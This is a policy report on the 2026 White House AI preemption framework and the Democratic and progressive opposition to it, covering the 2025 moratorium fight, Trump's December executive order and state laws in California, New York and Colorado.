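# Democratic and progressive opposition to the 2026 White House AI framework

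## Federal preemption of state AI laws and the failed attempts of 2025

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page document, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations*. It set out what President Donald Trump's administration wanted in a national AI law, above all a clause overriding many existing state AI laws. The framework has no legal force. Democrats in Congress and progressive groups rejected it. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, called it "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, the White House advisers responsible for it, said a bipartisan bill was within reach.

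The dispute over federal preemption was almost a year old when the White House released its AI framework in 2026. In 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. After both attempts failed, Trump issued an executive order. Democrats had already worked out most of their objections to the framework during those fights.

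### What preemption does to a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's legal primer *Federal Preemption* describes two ways it can happen. Congress can say explicitly in a statute that it displaces state laws, or courts can infer that intent from the statute's structure and purpose. The AI dispute is mostly about explicit clauses, such as a provision in a federal bill barring states from regulating how companies train AI models.

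How much authority a state loses depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may not have weaker pollution standards than the federal ones but may adopt stricter ones, and they have. From 2027, New York law will require AI companies to report a dangerous incident within 72 hours. If Congress gave companies 15 days, New York could keep its shorter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

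A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. House Republicans wrote a ten-year version in 2025. A moratorium doesn't have to include a federal rule, so a state's law can lapse with nothing to replace it. A carve-out is a category of state law that a preemption clause expressly leaves in force, such as laws protecting children online. Lawyers call the wording that creates a carve-out a savings clause. Duke University (2022) describes a floor as essentially express preemption with a savings clause for stricter state laws. Negotiations over preemption therefore tend to turn into negotiations over which state laws to exempt.

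### The state laws at stake

Democrats wrote the three state laws that figure most in the dispute. California and New York enacted the country's strictest safety rules for AI developers in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions about people.

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, address the risks they find, and protect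 their models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The law also bans companies from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according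 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

SB 53 is more a disclosure law than a set of safety standards. No official approves a model before release, and each company writes the framework that binds it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers' concessions to opponents included dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as filling a gap that the federal government had failed to fill. The law also leaves room for Congress by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

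Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, a week after the White House framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced the original definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

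Some differences remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office.

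The main Republican argument, that companies face a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, looks fairly weak so far for frontier developers. California and New York use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same list of topics for a developer's framework, so a company that has written a framework for California has done most of the work of writing one for New York. Wiley's lawyers nonetheless call the New York act another unique state standard and see it as in tension with Trump's push for a single federal law. The patchwork argument is stronger for the many other state AI measures, which reach far smaller companies and follow no common model.

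Colorado is a better example for the critics. Its 2024 act, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs or loans. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A business was presumed to have done so if it ran a risk management program, completed impact assessments, reviewed each system every year and offered people an appeal to a human where feasible. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime", and then formed a working group to revise it.

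That law never took effect in its original form. Legislators postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the change as a move from duties of care and risk assessments to notices. From 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it, a business must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about their education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. They can then ask the business to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix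 a violation first. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the replacement passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6. Opponents of preemption can cite the replacement as evidence that a state can correct its own law without help from Congress, though supporters can answer that the correction took two years and a federal lawsuit.

### Why Republicans needed seven Democrats

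Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats throughout this period. Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which lets the minority block a final vote. An ordinary preemption bill therefore needed at least seven votes from Democrats and the two independents who sit with them, plus one more for every Republican who did not support it.

In 2025, Republicans tried three ways to get past the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The first was budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending measures that needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions that bear on the federal budget. The second was a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact each year. Such a bill still needs 60 votes, but a senator who dislikes one clause has to weigh it against the rest of the bill, which may include items such as military pay. The third was an executive order, which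 a president can sign without a vote in Congress but which has less legal power than a statute.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the reconciliation bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill", and the House passed it in May 2025. Tene estimated in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, backed the moratorium in the Senate. The committee's version of 5 June made $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections, conditional on the ten-year moratorium, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The link to federal spending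 helped the moratorium qualify for a reconciliation bill.

It also gave Democrats their first line of attack. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that states would have to choose between enforcing consumer protections and accepting broadband money, and that even the revised wording of late June put the program's full $42 billion at risk. On 18 June she held a virtual roundtable with Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and the attorneys general of both their states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which is Cantwell's own account, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that Republican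 senators objected because they valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to put internet grants at risk.

The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and both Kratsios and Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Kratsios and Sacks, who would ask Democrats for votes in 2026, had backed a ban with no federal standard the year before.

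In the last days before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker, five-year moratorium, but Blackburn then backed out. On the evening of 30 June, she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to strike the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early the next morning, during a 27-hour run of amendment votes. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Hours later the Senate passed the bill itself 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, as Inside Privacy notes.

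Opponents of preemption have cited the 99 to 1 vote ever since, but it does not show that nearly all senators opposed preemption in general. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, which suggests that many Republicans were abandoning a lost provision rather than changing their minds about state regulation. Blackburn's objection was conditional. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own, and named the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. Cantwell welcomed the vote partly because it left room to work on a national framework. The Senate had rejected a ban on state laws with no national protections in their place, and senators had not been asked whether they would accept preemption that came with a real federal standard.

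### The defense bill

The idea returned in July, when the administration's AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered burdensome. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Trump backed the plan the next day on Truth Social, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. He wrote that Republicans could add the standard to the NDAA or pass it separately.

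Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill". Quinlan (2025) also spoke to Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology for *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Walter saw no argument that the measure was related to defense, and took its return after such a heavy defeat as a sign of what technology companies were buying with their lobbying money. The text was not public in November, so his inference could not be checked against it. Opponents often drew the same inference in 2026.

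On 3 December Clarke and 43 colleagues, all Democrats, wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees asking them to keep any moratorium or preemption out of the bill. The signers were about a fifth of the party's House members and ranged from progressives such as Greg Casar and Summer Lee to more centrist members such as Jake Auchincloss and Greg Landsman. In the release from the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025), they first pointed out that all 50 states had introduced AI legislation that year and that 38 had adopted or enacted around 100 measures. They argued that overriding the states would "stomp on state autonomy" and leave a "regulatory vacuum" in which large technology companies could do as they liked. In the letter they cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots marketed to children as harms already occurring.

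Clarke and the other signers also wrote that state laws were "the only recourse" consumers had. That overstates the case, because the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and federal civil rights laws also cover AI companies. But Congress had passed nothing comparable to SB 53 or Colorado's act, so a moratorium would have left a gap on those subjects. Clarke wanted state laws to stand "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner", which is close to what Blackburn had argued on the eve of the Senate vote and allows for a national law.

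The provision failed, possibly because of the campaign against it. In *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order* (2025), released on 8 December, Senator Edward Markey noted that the new defense bill contained no preemption of state AI laws. By then Trump had announced that he would act without Congress. Markey attributed this to Big Tech, which, having failed twice in Congress, was "turning to the politician it knows is open for business".

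### The December order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot cancel a state law, because preemption needs an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The order therefore relies on lawsuits, money and the existing powers of agencies.

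The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband (BEAD) money that does not go to building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider limiting their discretionary grants to states that had not passed such a law or that promised not to enforce one. Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules, and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when a state law that forces a model to alter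 truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

Finally, Trump instructed Sacks and Kratsios to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal law. That instruction led to the March framework. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reform) or a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

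Kratsios later cited these carve-outs as evidence of restraint, but they limit only what the two advisers could recommend to Congress, not what the task force could do. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the administration wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill that would have required AI developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers then wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned".

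Colorado's AI act was the only state law that Trump criticized by name. His order claims that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". The 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care but gave no instructions about outputs, so this was a prediction about how companies would protect themselves, and no court has tested it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. A federal magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Colorado's attorney general and xAI had jointly requested the pause, so it was not a ruling on the merits. The new statute has since dropped the duty that Trump objected to. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the lawsuit among the causes, though it was probably not the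 only one, since Polis had wanted changes since 2024. As of May, xAI was preparing a new request for an injunction.

### What Democrats were already objecting to

On the day Trump signed the order, Clarke spoke at a House subcommittee meeting on children's online safety bills. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) contains much of what she would argue in 2026. She told colleagues it would be "detrimental" for Congress to put "any kind of ceiling" on children's safety and privacy, because technology changes daily and brings new harms. She said Republicans had offered no federal alternative "other than preemption", and that it was "no mistake" that their one proposal freed AI and Big Tech companies "from all oversight". She asked them to get over "this preemption fad", staff the FTC fully and write a federal privacy standard.

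"All oversight" is an exaggeration for the same reason as "the only recourse". The argument about ceilings is stronger, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. States amend their laws every year, but Congress had yet to pass a general privacy law after years of trying, so a federal limit set too low could stay that way for a long time. The usual reply is that a startup cannot follow 50 sets of changing rules. Clarke did not address this in her statement, but she wanted a national standard that "we can build off", which would presumably be a floor and leave some differences among state rules in place.

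Civil rights groups also objected to the order. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Executive Order Tracker* warned that biased algorithms already make it harder for qualified Black applicants to get jobs and mortgages, and that states trying to prevent this would now risk losing broadband money their residents needed. Cantwell had made the same argument in June, but the tracker was more specific about who would be harmed. Nine days before the order, Clarke and other members of the caucus had proposed a federal remedy, the AI Civil Rights Act, which would hold companies accountable for harm that their AI tools cause.

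In the Senate, Markey tried to cut off funding for the order. Apart from its title, his States' Right to Regulate AI Act (2025) is a single sentence forbidding the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order. Without money, the Justice Department could not staff a task force and the Commerce Department could not compile its list. Markey introduced the bill on 17 December and, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025), also filed it as an amendment to a government spending package, using the must-pass tactic that Scalise had tried in November. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) names Cory Booker, Adam Schiff, Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders among the backers. AIP's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists nine Democratic cosponsors, one independent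 and no Republicans.

No Republican cosponsored Markey's bill against their own president's order, not even Blackburn and Collins, who had helped him strike the moratorium in July. Axios saw a difficulty for Democrats too, since Congress still had to write its own plan for regulating AI and agree on how far it should go. Neither Markey's bill nor the GUARDRAILS Act, which Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced in March 2026 to repeal the order, offered such a plan.

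In January 2026, Kratsios appeared before a House science subcommittee, his first appearance before Congress since the order. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the full committee, told him she believed the order was unconstitutional and that Congress should not preempt the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing". The subcommittee's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte of California, sounded more accommodating than his party's leaders had in 2025. He wanted "a federal lane" and "a state lane", in which Congress would first define what belonged to interstate commerce and states would be free to experiment outside it. According to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, Kratsios promised to work with Congress on "a viable solution" but would not say what the national standard would cover or when members would see it.

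## What the March 2026 framework asked Congress to do

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a little over 30 recommendations in short bullet points over three pages. None is in statutory language, so Congress would have to draft the law. The document also contains no orders to federal agencies, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Most of the opposition concerned the last of the framework's seven sections, on state laws, and a few sentences elsewhere that limit what Congress would do.

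### The seven areas

The first section, on children, places the most new duties on companies. If minors are likely to use an AI service, Congress would require it to check users' ages, for instance by asking a parent, and to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to manage privacy settings, screen time and content. In the second section, on communities, the White House asked Congress to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, strengthen action against AI-enabled scams and help small businesses adopt AI. This section also contains the framework's one recommendation on national security, that the relevant agencies should be able to understand the most capable models and plan for the concerns they raise.

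The administration said it believes that training AI models on copyrighted works is legal, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also asked Congress to "consider" letting copyright holders bargain collectively with AI companies, and protecting people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. The fourth section, on free speech, would stop federal officials from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, saw some tension between that principle and the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The fifth section calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules, and for easier access to federal data. The sixth would add AI training to existing education and job programs and expand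 federal research on how AI changes work. The seventh deals with preemption.

### Existing agencies and limited liability

In one of the disputed clauses, in the fifth section, the White House advised Congress against setting up a "new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It preferred to rely on existing regulators with expertise in particular fields and on "industry-led standards". National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, gives the likely division of work: the Securities and Exchange Commission for AI in finance, the Food and Drug Administration for health and the FTC for consumer matters.

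That arrangement suits a product with an obvious regulator, such as a diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose model has none until a hospital or a bank starts using it. Kraus points out that sector regulators concentrate on applications, so the clause would help shield AI development from federal rules while the preemption section shielded it from state ones. The text of the clause does not go quite that far, because Congress could still write duties for developers into a statute and have an existing agency enforce them. But the White House recommended hardly any such duties outside child safety, and it did not say whether the industry's standards would be binding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) warns that companies could find it more complicated to deal with several regulators and standards organizations than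 with a single AI regulator.

In the section on children, the White House advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and "ambiguous standards about permissible content", because either could lead to excessive litigation. Kratsios told The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that the administration wanted "specific standards and not ones that are ambiguous". A rule that a chatbot must remind a child to take a break every three hours is specific, whereas a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm leaves a court to decide afterwards what care was reasonable. Much of American injury law relies on duties of the second kind. The framework does not specify where between these two approaches liability becomes open-ended.

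Kraus found the warning ambiguous enough to apply to many child safety proposals. He reported that NetChoice, a technology trade association, had already cited it against an AI bill in Tennessee, although the White House had addressed the warning to Congress, not state legislatures.

### Three prohibitions and three carve-outs

The seventh section starts from a general rule. Congress should preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so that companies face a "minimally burdensome national standard" and "not fifty discordant ones". The White House then named three things that states should not do:

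- regulate AI development;
- unduly burden Americans' use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The wording on development and on third parties is absolute. A state could not regulate AI development even lightly, but it could burden the use of AI as long as the burden was not undue. The White House justified the ban on regulating development by calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. Davis Wright Tremaine found the interstate argument fair, though it expected disputes over what counts as development. *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, objects that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, not reasons why states cannot.

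States would keep their laws of general applicability, which are not specific to AI, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". They would keep their zoning laws, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes. They would also keep rules on their own use of AI, in procurement and in services such as policing and public schools. Kraus reads the zoning carve-out as fairly narrow, because the White House might treat other data center laws as regulation of AI development. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine judged the preemption modest compared with the administration's earlier positions, and Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) predicted that many businesses might still face a mixture of federal and state rules.

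The framework's prohibitions and carve-outs sometimes conflict, and it has no rule for which prevails. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of state product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective designs. Because that law applies to every industry, it seems to be protected as a law of general applicability. But it also generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. For instance, the driver's speeding would hardly excuse a carmaker whose brakes failed above the speed limit. An AI developer that put no safeguards in its model against making child sexual abuse images is in a similar position, yet it could argue that a lawsuit would penalize it for someone else's crime. The firm knew of no decision holding an AI developer liable for a design defect. A mother made that claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies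 after her son's suicide, but the parties settled.

### "Undue burdens" and other undefined terms

The general rule depends on the meaning of "undue burdens", which the White House did not define. Just Security traces the phrase to court decisions on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from obstructing interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Under the doctrine's *Pike* test, courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits.

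The White House version differs in two ways. It concerns burdens on the development and use of AI, so a law that does little to hinder trade between states could still fail for slowing AI adoption. It also does not mention benefits, so a court might have nothing to weigh against the burden. The word "undue" implies that some burdens are acceptable, and Congress could add a balancing test when it wrote the bill. Until it did, it was unclear how much expense or paperwork would be too much.

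The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws might have helped. It was due on 11 March, but the department had not announced it by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

"General applicability" is almost as uncertain. Just Security finds no history of the term in preemption statutes and presumes that it came from constitutional law, such as the religious freedom cases in which courts ask whether a law singles out religion. Here a court would ask whether a law singles out AI. The law firm Goodwin's alert *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) raises the question of whether a law would do so merely by mentioning AI. Some states, for example, require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to all employers, but the audit requirement applies only to those that use the tools.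 The White House did not say whether a court should look at the ban or the audit requirement.

The framework also does not define "AI development." According to Just Security, a state rule requiring companies to audit their training data for bias before releasing a model to consumers could count as regulating either development or deployment. The line would be even harder to draw for AI agents that retrieve data and adjust their own parameters while they work. The framework does not define "child" either, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the protections might cover everyone under 18 or only those under 13, as in the main federal law on children's online privacy.

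### Four state measures under these tests

California's SB 53, the safety law for frontier developers, seems the easiest to classify. It specifically regulates AI, so the carve-out for general laws does not protect it, and much of it concerns development. Kraus thinks the requirement to publish safety frameworks is more likely to be preempted than the duty to report incidents, which he treats as a rule about deployment. Just Security, by contrast, counts reporting requirements on frontier developers among the clearest targets for preemption.

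The text of SB 53, in AGORA, seems to weaken Kraus's distinction. An incident report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. One reportable incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That can happen before any customer has access, so the ban on regulating development could also cover part of the reporting duty. The clause on third parties has little bearing on SB 53, which penalizes a company for its own failures to publish, report or follow its framework.

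Colorado's law mainly regulates the use of AI. A bank employee can lawfully turn down a loan application without AI, so Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the White House meant to preempt rules on automated decisions. Kraus thought the White House might have had Colorado's 2024 act in mind, whose requirements for risk programs and impact assessments did not apply to humans making the same decisions. The replacement law requires less, but its duties still apply only when software materially influences a decision. It is unclear from the framework's text whether those duties are an undue burden.

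The Colorado replacement also requires developers to give business customers documentation on a system's limitations and, as far as the developers know them, the categories of its training data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A court could treat that requirement as regulating either development or sales. On liability, Colorado has moved closer to what the White House wanted. In discrimination lawsuits, a developer is liable for its share of the fault, and generally not liable at all when a customer uses the system outside its intended purpose. The state's older discrimination laws apply whether or not AI is involved, so they would survive as laws of general applicability.

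The hardest case is a chatbot law that protects minors. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) is California's law on companion chatbots, systems that can keep up a relationship with a user. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Operators must also have a protocol on suicide and self-harm for users of any age. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

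If the carve-out covers every state law that protects children, most of California's chatbot law survives. A legal analysis in National Law Review read it this way, saying the White House had deliberately preserved state authority over child safety. But if a child safety law must also be generally applicable, the California law fails, because it applies only to chatbots. Kraus treats this narrower reading as a real possibility, and The Daily Signal reported that child safety experts feared it.

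The framework's wording favors the narrow reading. It gives "particular laws to protect children" as an example of "laws of general applicability", and its section on children likewise mentions only "generally applicable laws", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. The December order supports the broader reading, since its instruction to spare state AI laws on child safety would mean little if it covered only laws that don't mention AI.

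The other clauses also leave the chatbot law in doubt. Humans may lawfully keep each other company without reminders every three hours, so an operator could argue that requiring the reminders burdens lawful activity. That argument would not work against the provision on sexual images, because an adult who sent such images to a child would generally be breaking the law. The White House wanted Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but did not say whether states could require more.

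Kratsios suggested in an interview that the clause on lawful activity would also cover state laws "banning particular verticals". According to Kraus, Kratsios was reacting to a New York bill on chatbots that practice certain professions without a license, for instance by giving legal advice. Nevada and Illinois already apply their bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. Those states also bar unlicensed humans from practicing therapy, so their laws seem to fall outside the wording of the clause, even if Kratsios meant to include them.

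Procurement rules have the clearest protection. On 30 March, ten days after the White House released the framework, Newsom gave California agencies 120 days to recommend certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would have to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) concludes that the order appears designed to fit "squarely within this carve-out".

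How far the protection extends is still unclear. Newsom's order, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, describes procurement as a powerful tool "to shape market behavior". The carve-out covers requirements on "a state's own use of AI", and a condition on how a vendor treats its other customers may go beyond that. The order also directs a state official to review federal decisions that label a company a supply chain risk. If the official finds a label improper, California agencies will get guidance that lets them keep buying from the company. Choosing suppliers is procurement, but the White House also wanted to keep states out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government", which could well include judgments about national security.

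### What the framework leaves out

*The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the framework "an immensely reasonable baseline" for Congress. But the foundation found that it does not require frontier companies to test their models for safety or be open about their work, and does not protect whistleblowers in the industry. The foundation said such provisions are common in state laws like those of California and New York, and urged Congress to set national transparency and disclosure duties "sooner rather than later". By October, Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

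Legal writers found many other omissions. Just Security lists algorithmic discrimination in jobs, loans, housing and insurance, along with AI-assisted surveillance, medical uses and disinformation. Kraus adds adults' privacy, technical methods for identifying AI-generated content, autonomous weapons and export controls. The omission of discrimination matters more for preemption than some of the others, because Congress could override Colorado's law on automated decisions without replacing it. States do not run export controls or equip the armed forces, so they lose no powers when the framework leaves those subjects out. Goodwin also mistakenly listed national security as missing; the second section has a recommendation on it. CSET says more accurately that frontier risks are not a major focus of the document.

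Congress could fill these gaps without departing from the framework, provided it created no new rulemaking body, and the foundation expected Congress to do so. But given the administration's preference for light regulation, CSET read the preemption section as a sign that the White House would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating these subjects and leave them unregulated at the federal level.

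## The Democratic response in Congress in March 2026

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Clarke's charge that the framework was "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech" in its report on the framework's release. She probably made the remark on or within a few days of 20 March, but the article doesn't give the occasion or include any other quotes from her. She made her argument more fully in earlier bills and letters, where her main concern is algorithmic bias.

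Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in September 2025. Clarke's office (2025) presented it as a way to make companies more open about using AI in decisions on housing, jobs, credit and education. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue would have to test such systems before and after launching them and file public reports with the FTC, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. In December, Clarke joined Markey and Representatives Summer Lee and Pramila Jayapal in reintroducing the AI Civil Rights Act. Legisletter's *H.R. 6356* describes audits, disclosures and steep penalties meant to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, health care and policing. The sponsors argued that Black Americans should be able to apply for a loan or a job without an algorithm's bias counting against them, according to TheGrio's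 *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025). Both bills are still in committee, according to Legisletter. Clarke had told FedScoop earlier, when she joined the House's bipartisan AI task force, that she was "not happy about the time it's taken" Congress to act.

Yvette Clarke's record gives her a stronger objection than the slogan does. In her office's December release, she had named "algorithmic harms and bias" among the things a comprehensive federal law had to address. The framework did not meet that condition. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* points out that the only algorithmic discrimination the framework mentions is against viewpoints and speech. That gap would matter regardless of who wrote the framework. The slogan is about who wrote it, and Common Dreams quoted no evidence for that claim.

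### Markey's refusal

Edward Markey, who sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, rejected the framework without naming any terms on which he would accept preemption. His office titled his response *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026), although it addressed the framework, not an order. He said Trump was "continuing to repay Big Tech's campaign donations" by trying to block states from protecting their communities. He urged Congress to reject the proposal and pass his States' Right to Regulate AI Act.

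Markey did not name a donor or an amount, or link any donation to a particular clause. His bill would not have stopped the framework, because Congress could pass a preemption law whether or not it had funded the December order. His other demand, that Congress "continue blocking" Republican efforts at preemption, mattered more in practice because Democrats had the votes in the Senate to do that.

He supported federal AI rules and was a sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act. Republicans could in principle have offered him some of that bill's protections in return for supporting preemption, but nothing in his March statement suggests that he would have accepted.

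### Keeping state laws until Congress acts

Don Beyer of Virginia made a narrower argument. He co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that the White House wanted to preempt state laws without "clear, enforceable federal guardrails". He said states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development, deployment, and use". He had made a similar argument in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025), where he said that Congress had been slow and that states were "wisely taking the lead".

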